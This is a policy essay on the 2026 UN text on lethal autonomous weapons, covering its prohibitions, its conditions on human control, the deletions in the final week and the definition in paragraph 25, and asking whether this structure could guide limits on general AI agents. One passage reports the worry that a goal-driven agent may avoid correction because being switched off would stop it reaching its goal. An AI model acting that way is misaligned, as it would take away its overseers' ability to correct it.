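# Banning some systems and regulating the rest: the UN autonomous weapons text as a model for limits on AI capabilities

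## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the proposals to limit AI capabilities

A two-tier rule prohibits one class of systems or uses and permits the rest under conditions. Governments have been discussing such a rule for autonomous weapons for several years, and on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva adopted by consensus a non-binding text with this structure. In a separate debate about general-purpose AI, some people want to prohibit systems with certain abilities, regardless of how their owners use them, and regulate the others. The two proposals have the same formal structure, so the weapons text is a natural place to look for a model.

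### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks and attacks its own targets after a person has switched it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure the weapon's surroundings, such as heat, movement or weight. The weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile", a general description like the infrared signature of a type of tank, and strikes if they match. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know which object or person will set it off, or exactly when and where.

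The simplest example is a landmine, which uses no AI. Its target profile is pressure above some threshold, so either a soldier or a farmer can set it off. Warships' anti-missile guns work on the same principle with much better sensors, and a crew member watches them and can stop them. An AI-based example is a drone that circles an area while image-recognition software searches its camera feed for armoured vehicles, then dives on whatever the software classifies as one. Drones of roughly this sort are already in combat. In *Slaughterbots are here*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, cites a *New York Times* report from August 2026 of a drone "guided entirely by A.I." that killed three civilians.

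These weapons are autonomous because no human chooses the particular target. A missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer chose does not count, however sophisticated its guidance, and neither does software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. US policy makes much the same distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Defense Department classifies weapons by the operator's role and gives little weight to technical sophistication. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets and a person can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets with no further intervention. The ICRC and US definitions still differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons and the US directive excludes.

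The UN talks use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, for systems that identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target without intervention by a human operator.

### The convention and its protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Magnus Løvold, who reported on the latest round in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describes it as a framework convention with five protocols. The main treaty contains general provisions. Each protocol is an additional agreement with rules on one kind of weapon, and states decide separately which protocols to accept. States could therefore add a sixth protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) without renegotiating the main treaty or the existing protocols.

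The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has precedents for both parts of a two-tier rule. Protocol IV, from 1995, prohibits blinding laser weapons, and states agreed on it before armies had used such lasers widely. Protocol III restricts the use of incendiary weapons without banning them. States first restricted mines under the CCW, then banned anti-personnel mines altogether in a separate treaty in 1997. The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one party can block a decision.

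### Three principles from the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how and against whom the parties to a conflict may use force. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. The UN text relies on three of the law's principles.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, so an army may fire on a tank but not on the ambulance behind it. Proportionality prohibits attacking a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying one supply truck with a bomb that would also flatten a crowded market would break this rule. The principle of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as striking a munitions depot at night when its workers have gone home, or calling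 off the strike if a bus pulls up outside.

A soldier with a rifle can apply these rules to the scene in front of him, but with an autonomous weapon the judgement has to come earlier. As the ICRC reads the law, the commander must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is manageable for some targets. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that reacts to a type of utility truck used by enemy soldiers may well hit the same model carrying fleeing civilians. People are harder still, because a sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

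Some governments do not share the ICRC's view that new international law is needed. In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, which the United Nations transcribed under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that he saw advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for additional prohibitions.

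Humanitarian law also bans outright any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning one that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this ban already covers any weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, such as one whose machine-learning software changes its behaviour after launch. Much of the disagreement over the prohibition tier is about how far this ban reaches and whether states should add to it.

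### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The parties to the CCW first took up the subject in 2013, when they gave their chair a mandate to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to the formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which began work in November 2017, and the group's guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles state, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them, but they did not ban any weapon. By then, delegations were split among those favoring a treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures.

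Two-tier proposals emerged in 2021 and 2022. In May 2021, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for restrictions on all others. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) recorded several options that delegations had discussed, including one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law). Eleven states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft Protocol VI to the same session.

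People have used "two-tier" to mean different things, though. Olivia Le Poidevin's Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) describes talks about banning weapons that do not comply with existing law and regulating the rest. The Future of Life Institute describes a ban on systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, understand and explain. The first ban adds little, since using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The second is a new prohibition, at least for governments that do not accept the ICRC's reading of existing law.

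The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023. That year the CCW parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, revising a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The group adopted a version of that draft as the set of elements on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the parties agreed on a new mandate to develop rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be binding (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

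### General AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines with little human direction. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the program, guesses at the cause, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. A general AI agent can work this way on many kinds of tasks, such as booking travel and analysing laboratory data, because its underlying model was not built for one function.

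At the end of 2026, the strongest AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they do a growing share of research. They can also find security flaws in software. Unlike a missile-defence gun, which engineers build for a known purpose, an agent that can find a flaw to repair it has most of what it needs to exploit it. Its developers usually learn how good it is at either task by testing it after training.

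Some people conclude that AI should stay restricted to tools or narrow systems. A tool does what someone asks and then waits, as a translation program does. A narrow system handles one kind of problem, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Supporters of this restriction worry about misuse and control. A general agent gives whoever runs it many skills, including some its maker never meant to sell. An agent that works towards a goal for days, with access to money and computers, can do a lot of damage if the goal is slightly wrong. It may also have reason to avoid correction, because it cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off. Supporters add that narrow systems might provide much of what people hope for from AI, such as new medicines, with less of this risk.

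The tool proposal faces serious objections. Much of the commercial value of agents comes from not having to supervise them, so a rule that keeps a person involved at every step would give up much of that value. Tools and agents are also hard to separate, because a short program can turn a question-answering system into a crude agent by feeding the model's answers back to it as new instructions. And a narrow system can be dangerous in its own field, as a program that designs toxic molecules would be. The strength of the proposal depends mainly on how much of AI's usefulness would remain without generality and autonomy, which nobody has measured well.

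### Limits on use, capability and autonomy

Proposals for restricting either weapons or AI tend to mix up three different things that a rule can limit.

| Limit on | What the rule restricts | Example for weapons | Example for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | What people do with a system | No activation where civilians are present | No using an agent to break into other people's computers |
| Capability | What a system can do, whatever its owner intends | No anti-personnel mines in any arsenal | No building or running an agent that can break into well-defended networks |
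| Autonomy | How much a system does without a person | An operator must approve each target | A person must approve each action outside a test environment |

Capability and autonomy are easy to confuse because the most alarming systems have a lot of both, but a system can have one without much of the other. A landmine can do almost nothing, but it does that one thing with no human involvement. A long-range guided missile is far more capable, yet less autonomous as long as an officer chooses the target. Similarly, an AI model that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, but only answers questions, has a dangerous capability and hardly any autonomy, while a thermostat runs by itself for years without being a cause for concern.

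The limits do affect one another in practice. An agent that has to wait for approval at each step gets less done, so limiting its autonomy also reduces its effective capability. And the more capable an agent is, the harder it is for the person approving its actions to understand their purpose, so approval can become a formality.

Most of the restrictions under discussion in Geneva limit use and autonomy. The ICRC's list of limits for systems that would be regulated rather than banned covers the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, the presence of civilians, and a human supervisor's ability to intervene. Weapons law comes closest to a capability limit when it bans a whole class of device, as in the 1997 mine treaty, which covers production and stockpiling as well as use. Such a ban works on objects that an inspector can recognise and count. The expert group has also been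 careful to avoid AI in general. Digital Watch notes that the group warned against hampering civilian research in its 2017 report, and in 2019 opposed restricting autonomous technologies solely because they could be used in weapons.

A capability limit on general AI agents would directly affect that civilian research. It would cover systems that have no fixed purpose and are used more often by companies than by armies, mostly outside armed conflict, where the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions do not apply. These differences leave open whether a structure that governments wrote for one kind of weapon can be used to limit general AI agents.

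## What the UN text prohibits and what it regulates

Delegations worked through several versions of the rolling text. The version dated 18 December 2025 shows both tiers at close to full length, before the cuts of September 2026. *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, has five short parts. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, recall some principles of humanitarian law, set out prohibitions and a requirement of human judgement and control, recommend reviews and tests, and deal with accountability. Delegations accepted the text only provisionally, because no clause had consensus until all of them did.

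### The prohibitions

The December draft has four prohibitions. The broadest forbids any use of a LAWS that by nature causes unnecessary suffering, is "inherently indiscriminate", or is "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". It applies to a type of weapon, however carefully an army uses it.

Very few weapons would meet that description. Suppose a drone attacks anything that its software classifies as a truck. An army that used it over a town would break the law, because it would hit delivery vans. But using it over a stretch of desert where the only vehicles belong to an enemy supply column might be lawful, so this clause probably does not cover the drone. The clause would cover only a weapon that is unlawful wherever it is used, for instance because it picks targets at random or carries a munition that another treaty bans.

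A separate clause on effects deals with the truck drone over the town. It prohibits using a LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as far as humanitarian law requires in that situation. A commander may be able to anticipate an effect without being able to limit it. For example, he may know from tests that the drone mistakes one bus in twenty for a military truck, but have no way to limit the effect of those mistakes on a busy road. If the drone's software retrained itself in flight, he might be unable to anticipate what it would attack.

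Most of this clause restates existing law. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main modern treaty on the conduct of hostilities, already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. The new word, "anticipated", is a modest addition, because commanders must already estimate civilian harm and military advantage to weigh one against the other.

The draft also prohibits targeting civilians or civilian objects with LAWS, which restates the existing principle of distinction for these weapons. The remaining prohibition went beyond use to cover manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with the law, but the chair removed it in the last week.

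### The conditions

The draft's central condition for the systems it permits is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it describes as needed to ensure that the use and effects of the weapon are lawful. The draft does not define the phrase but lists measures that states should take, "inter alia", so the list is open-ended.

One measure is a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, especially as they apply to the effects of the system identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The same clause calls for "due regard for ethical considerations". For example, an officer could check what else is in the area before approving a two-hour drone patrol.

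Another measure limits the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of the operation, and the number of engagements that the system can undertake by itself. Each limit reduces what the commander has to foresee. A single drone with one warhead that patrols two square kilometres for twenty minutes can make at most one bad strike, in a place that somebody has just looked at. The same software could run on fifty drones that roam a province for three days, and they will come across schools, refugees and ambulances that nobody knew about at launch.

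The draft would also keep the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone sent against radar stations could fly around a storm or choose which of three radars to hit first, but if it found no radars, it could not switch to fuel trucks without a human stepping in. People could disagree about how much change is "significant".

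Somebody should be able to deactivate the weapon in good time, "and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall still meets the condition if it disables itself after a set period. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The part on reviews and testing applies before deployment and, where relevant, throughout the weapon's life. States should review the legality of a new LAWS, and do so again after any modification that significantly changes its targeting functions or expected effects. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train the people who command and operate it. They should also reduce bias in the data and "automation bias", people's tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. The part on accountability also calls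 for interfaces that operators can understand and internal procedures for investigating incidents.

The text uses "It is prohibited" for the prohibitions but the weaker "should" for the measures on human control and for the reviews and tests. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and argued that a binding instrument should make all the provisions for preventing harm legal requirements. It also asked the chair to delete "significant" from the clause on modifications, because a developer could avoid a new review by calling a software update minor.

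### Why "ban what cannot be controlled" is a loose summary

The December draft bans weapons and uses that would break humanitarian law. It includes human control only among the conditions, as a way of staying within that law. People often summarise the two tiers differently, as a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control and regulation of the others.

The two tests can produce different results. A navy might leave a torpedo on the seabed that fires only at the sound of one class of enemy submarine and disables itself after a week. Nobody can supervise the torpedo or call it back once it is in place, and many people would say that nobody controls it. The draft does not ban it, because the navy can anticipate what it will hit and how long it will stay active, and a timer is an acceptable form of deactivation. Under the draft, the navy exercised its control beforehand by choosing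 the target sound, the location and the time limit. By contrast, if an operator lets a drone attack a crowded market, the attack is prohibited even though he has full control, because he is watching the video feed and could stop the drone at any moment.

If control is a means to lawful results, a government can also argue that a very accurate weapon needs little human control. Türkiye came close to this position on the last day of the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of use. A rule that banned uncontrolled weapons as such would leave less room for that reading.

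The summary overstates the December draft's prohibition tier, which forbids little that was legal before. The summary is closer to what some governments and campaigners hope the text will become.

### The case for restating the law, and the case against

Some states that support the text see value even in prohibitions that repeat existing law. Humanitarian law is general, and governments can apply it to a new kind of weapon in very different ways. According to the United Nations transcript of September's preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate asked for legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two armies might agree that they must take feasible precautions but disagree about whether a month-old satellite image is enough or they must check the target area an hour before launch. Agreed limits on time and area would narrow that gap without changing the underlying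 principle.

Accountability is another reason. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a story ThePrint carried, that some states see gaps in existing law because it places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. The December draft addresses this by keeping responsibility with commanders and states throughout the weapon's life and not letting it pass to a machine. Lawyers who think the law already works this way would call that a restatement, but it would still have some use if a commander tried to blame the software.

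Several military powers, including the United States, never joined Additional Protocol I, so a common text can record their agreement on duties they have not accepted by treaty. Türkiye is not a party either, and its delegate guarded against this by saying that each "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. He added that Türkiye's acceptance did not acknowledge these as rules of customary law, which bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

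Restating a rule can also weaken it. If a text says that states "should" refrain from something the law already forbids, a government's lawyer can later cite it as evidence that the ban was only advice. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of this problem. He told the meeting on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Switzerland's delegate told the same meeting that his government would check whether the text preserved existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them".

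That standard is demanding and hard to reconcile with Austria's, because a text that never interprets the law cannot do much to clarify it. Repeating that attacks on civilians are illegal carries little risk but adds little. The useful clauses spell out what an old duty means for a machine, such as how long it may operate or what tests it must pass. States unwilling to take on new duties have the most reason to resist those clauses.

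The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) endorsed the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but proposed additions so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law.

### Rival ways of drawing the line

Nearly everyone in the talks was willing to discuss both prohibitions and regulations, but they disagreed about what belongs in each tier. An example that shows their differences is a small drone that circles over a street for an hour and attacks anyone its camera shows carrying a rifle.

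The ICRC would ban this drone. Its August paper proposed prohibiting the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that armed groups would get hold of the weapons, and that police forces would adopt them for law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

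For weapons that attack objects, the ICRC proposed restricting their use to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location or how people use them. A civilian bus, for example, is a lawful target while it carries troops but is protected again once they get off. If a drone received the bus's description in the morning, the bus could be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. A target profile for a tank goes out of date much more slowly because a tank is military by nature.

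This proposal goes well beyond existing law, under which soldiers are lawful targets and an army may shoot at them with almost any other weapon. An opponent could reply that a machine with good sensors might one day recognise surrender better than a frightened young soldier. The ICRC's case depends on how likely that is in real fighting, and on whether a ban with no exceptions for more capable machines would be easier to uphold than a case-by-case test. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Human Rights Watch also called for a ban on systems that target people, but accepted leaving it for later negotiations.

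In a 2022 working paper, France, Germany and five other European states drew the line between prohibition and regulation elsewhere. They proposed to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions by requiring appropriate human control and measures to reduce risk. This proposal best fits the popular summary. It would permit the rifle-seeking drone as long as a commander set its limits and took responsibility for it. Its weakness is that the banned category might be almost empty, because armies have little use for weapons completely outside their own commanders' control.

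In 2023 the United States and partners including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles that based both tiers on existing humanitarian law. The articles prohibited weapons that are unlawful by nature and autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or to cause excessive civilian harm. The remaining articles covered measures, such as testing and training, to keep other systems within the law. Under these articles, the rifle-seeking drone would be legal to own, but whether an army could lawfully use it over a particular street would depend on who else was there. This is the rival version closest to the December draft's prohibitions, though the draft's list of measures for human control comes more from states that wanted a treaty.

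Russia accepts that humanitarian law applies to the drone and sees no need for further prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law but said each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, the regulation tier would name human control as a topic and leave the rules to each government. Russia's disagreement with Austria is therefore more about whether other countries get a say in how humans control these weapons than about whether humans should control them.

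### From the July draft to the final week

The draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC had wanted to keep. But it now required the operation and functioning of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, none of which appears in the December version. Stop Killer Robots had called for these qualities, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

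The ICRC read this requirement with the prohibition on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. In its view, the two paragraphs together reflected the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks and put it into practice. The pairing makes sense because the prohibition states the result the law requires, and engineers can test for the four qualities before anyone has to rely on that result.

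Human Rights Watch valued four elements of the July paragraph on human control: oversight by a chain of command, operational limits, an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. It urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

The group met from 31 August. A list of documents from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) shows that the chair had already issued suggestions for further changes, and on the morning of Thursday 3 September he circulated a full revision. He dropped the paragraph on manufacture and made several smaller edits. Earlier wording asked states to ensure that users understood the weapon, and in den Bosch changed this to ensuring that they can understand it, since understanding itself is "difficult to ensure". He was right that no ministry can guarantee what an operator understands.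 But a state may be able to satisfy the new wording by supplying a manual that operators never read, which the old wording would not have allowed.

He kept the paragraph that had contained the four qualities. Some delegations complained that its terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law, so he added an explanation of what they required in this context.

Reactions that Thursday were mostly warm. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the text as it was. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" and a minimum, and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package. Belgium's delegate said that "the only way to build from here is up". The United States thought the revision handled the two-tier structure well and was a good enough basis for further talks, but still wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and make clear when something was not a legal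 principle. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that needed "fine-tuning".

The fine-tuning was extensive. On the Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The chair held a short formal session that afternoon, stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and called delegates back for 7:30 p.m. They adopted the report that night.

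The fullest account of the closed talks comes from the *Washington Post*, which spoke to three people familiar with them and reviewed documents. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of that story, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document on the final day. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, almost double the number that many other countries brought. The two delegations removed the requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch reported separately that explainability and traceability were also removed, along with the references to design and development.

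Anonymous accounts of closed talks deserve some caution, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions. But part of the story is on the public record. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, from "a few delegations" that he did not name.

The table compares the main provisions across the versions.

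| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change in substance |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No | No change |
| Restriction to military objects | Yes, as a "should" | No | No | Between December and July |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of unlawful LAWS | Yes | Yes | No | Chair's revision, 3 September |
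| Users' understanding of the weapon | They understand it | They understand it | They can understand it | Chair's revision, 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No | Yes | No | Kept with explanations on 3 September, then deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No | Final talks |
| Human assessment of the system's targeting | Yes | Yes | Reportedly deleted | Final talks |

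### What the deletions changed

The deletion that sounds most alarming, human review of AI-identified targets, may be a smaller change than it seems. The adopted report describes a LAWS as engaging targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on a blog about international law. A weapon that needs a person to review each target before an attack is arguably not a LAWS, so a rule requiring that review would fit poorly in this text. The December draft had no such rule either. It called for a human to assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the targeting functions, and Human Rights Watch described the July paragraph in similar terms. The newspaper was probably describing a later version of that clause. Losing it still matters, because it gave the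 legal assessment to a person and tied it to what the machine would actually do.

The phrase "human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns, because under the new wording a government could argue that an automatic safeguard, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary, counts as control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the adopted paragraph does make that clear, the reordering matters little.

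The final text also narrowed the body of law that the human role is meant to uphold. Earlier drafts referred to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text covers only humanitarian law, while in den Bosch later summarised it as "international law applicable in armed conflict". His phrase is a little broader, because some human rights law still applies in wartime. Under either version, the text is less useful than the earlier drafts for challenging a police force's drones, and police use was one of the ICRC's reasons for wanting an anti-personnel ban.

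The provision on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. The December text said that states "should" conduct them. On the last afternoon, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those in the nearly finished text that use "must". He added that each state would conduct the reviews in accordance with its own obligations, so a country that is not party to Additional Protocol I may have gained no new duty. For parties to the protocol, the stronger verb at least removes the suggestion that review is optional.

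The most serious loss is the deletion of predictability and reliability from the text. Delegations removed both terms entirely, though they could have moved them into a list of recommended practices. There were reasonable arguments for deleting them. Humanitarian law has no agreed test for either term, and the United States had said it wanted the text to separate law from everything else. Because no weapon is perfectly predictable, a government might also fear that an undefined standard would expose lawful systems to challenge after any accident. The chair had tried to meet this concern by explaining the terms.

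In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The two-tier structure survived, with prohibitions in one part and conditions in another. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a lethal autonomous weapons system in different circumstances. The text no longer names the properties that would make this understanding possible. An army that has tested its drone ten times on a clear day can therefore claim to understand what it will do, just as an army that has tested it ten thousand times in smoke, rain and traffic can.

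## Defining which systems the rules cover

A drafter has to settle the definition first, because the bans and the duties apply only to systems that meet it. In the UN text, the definition is paragraph 25. The ICRC called it the foundation for all the later provisions and urged states not to narrow it. Delegates were still arguing about its wording in the last week.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

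The adopted paragraph describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Three subparagraphs qualify this description, and the chair called the whole paragraph a working characterization, meaning that later negotiators can change it.

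Drafts up to the summer of 2026 used the phrase "functionally integrated" for components, which the adopted text replaces with "operating together". In an article for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, compares the two phrases. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The new wording is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third component may launch the strike, and these roles can change from one strike to the next, so nobody can list in advance the parts that make up the weapon.

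The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one in simpler language. Britain preferred it because "functionally integrated" had no understood definition. Sari's doubt still seems justified, because integrating components takes deliberate engineering, while components can operate together simply because somebody has just connected them.

The words "capable of" also widen the class. On 31 August, China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate was thinking of devices that mark or light up a battlefield and might kill someone by accident. The chair answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was designed to shoot down aircraft but proved excellent against tanks. On the final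 afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that only capability counts, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests based on a system's purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone with a fully automatic mode is a LAWS even if its owners normally approve each target.

Sari also argues that the words, read literally, could cover a single sensor because it can contribute to an autonomous strike. Parties to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. He is not sure anyone intended this.

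The reference to loss of life, by contrast, narrows the class. South Korea and Australia were among those who wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon took off a civilian's leg without killing him, since humanitarian law protects people from injury as well as death. The compromise mentions death in the main sentence and adds a subparagraph saying that a non-lethal use does not take a system out of the class. "Results in" could still be read as describing what actually happened, so the chair explained that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. A system that can kill therefore stays in the class even when it only wrecks a bridge, but one that could injure people and never kill them would probably fall outside.

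"Without intervention" is the hardest phrase to apply, because people always choose the area, load the target profile and decide how close a match has to be. Subparagraph A therefore distinguishes a category of targets from a specific target. A system is in the class if people only describe a category and the machine finds the members, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified themselves. So a missile fired at four tanks that an officer has seen at a crossroads is outside the definition, and a drone sent to attack any tank in the valley is inside it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a real system of the second kind, Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library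 of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval.

Ireland's delegate pointed out that the longer a system operates, the less reliable an operator's original assessment of the target becomes. The chair tried requiring attackers to also determine the moment of engagement, but Singapore objected that nobody knows exactly when a torpedo or missile will hit, so the phrase could extend the rules to ordinary munitions.

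The word "and" may create another gap. The group's 2019 conclusions referred to autonomy in identification, selection "or" engagement, while paragraph 25 requires all three. A government could try to avoid the definition by giving one of the three jobs to a person, even one who approves whatever the machine proposes. Sari takes this worry seriously but does not think "or" would solve it. If a person truly chooses the individual target, the machine only delivers force, and subparagraph A already excludes it. He would drop "identify", which delegations have used in at least five senses, from detecting an object to deciding that it is a lawful target. He thinks it is better to ask which parts of target selection people complete before launch and which parts they leave to the machine.

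### Defining a system by what it does

Paragraph 25 defines the systems it covers by three functions, regardless of the technology that performs them. The same test applies to the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, and to a new drone with a neural network on board. Sari traces this method to the ICRC, which introduced the idea of "critical functions" in 2014. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight control and fault-finding without raising much concern, so the ICRC singled out the functions whose automation does raise concern.

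Nigeria and Bulgaria praised the technology-neutral wording. With it, delegates did not have to agree on what counts as AI, and a new kind of software will not make the definition obsolete. But it can also cover old equipment that few people want to restrict. Czechia asked the group not to automatically cover missile defences and the systems that protect armoured vehicles from incoming fire.

The method works for weapons because they all have one critical moment, when the system applies force to a target. A general AI agent has no equivalent. In one afternoon, an agent might answer a customer, pay an invoice, delete a database and order chemicals for a laboratory. A drafter could instead list several critical functions, such as spending money, copying itself to other computers and changing its own code. But that list would cover payroll software and automatic backups, and it would miss an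 agent that persuades an employee to take the dangerous step.

### What a definition of AI agents could use instead

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe an agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. Each dimension has several grades, and an agent's grades together form its profile. A driverless taxi would rank high on autonomy and physical effects but low on generality. Profiles are good for comparing systems, but a law also needs a cut-off, which could be set at many points across the four dimensions.

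Five properties are obvious candidates for that cut-off. Each makes mistakes in both directions when a drafter uses it alone.

| Property | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | A spam filter that nobody supervises | A chatbot that can guide a user through an attack on a power grid |
| Generality | A small chatbot that does many things badly | An agent that does nothing except break into computers |
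| Training compute | A huge model that only forecasts the weather | A small model trained on a stronger model's answers |
| Measured capability | A strong model that its owner uses only for proofreading | A model with an ability that its testers failed to bring out |
| Access to tools | A shopping assistant that can only fill a basket | A strong model that a customer will connect to tools next week |

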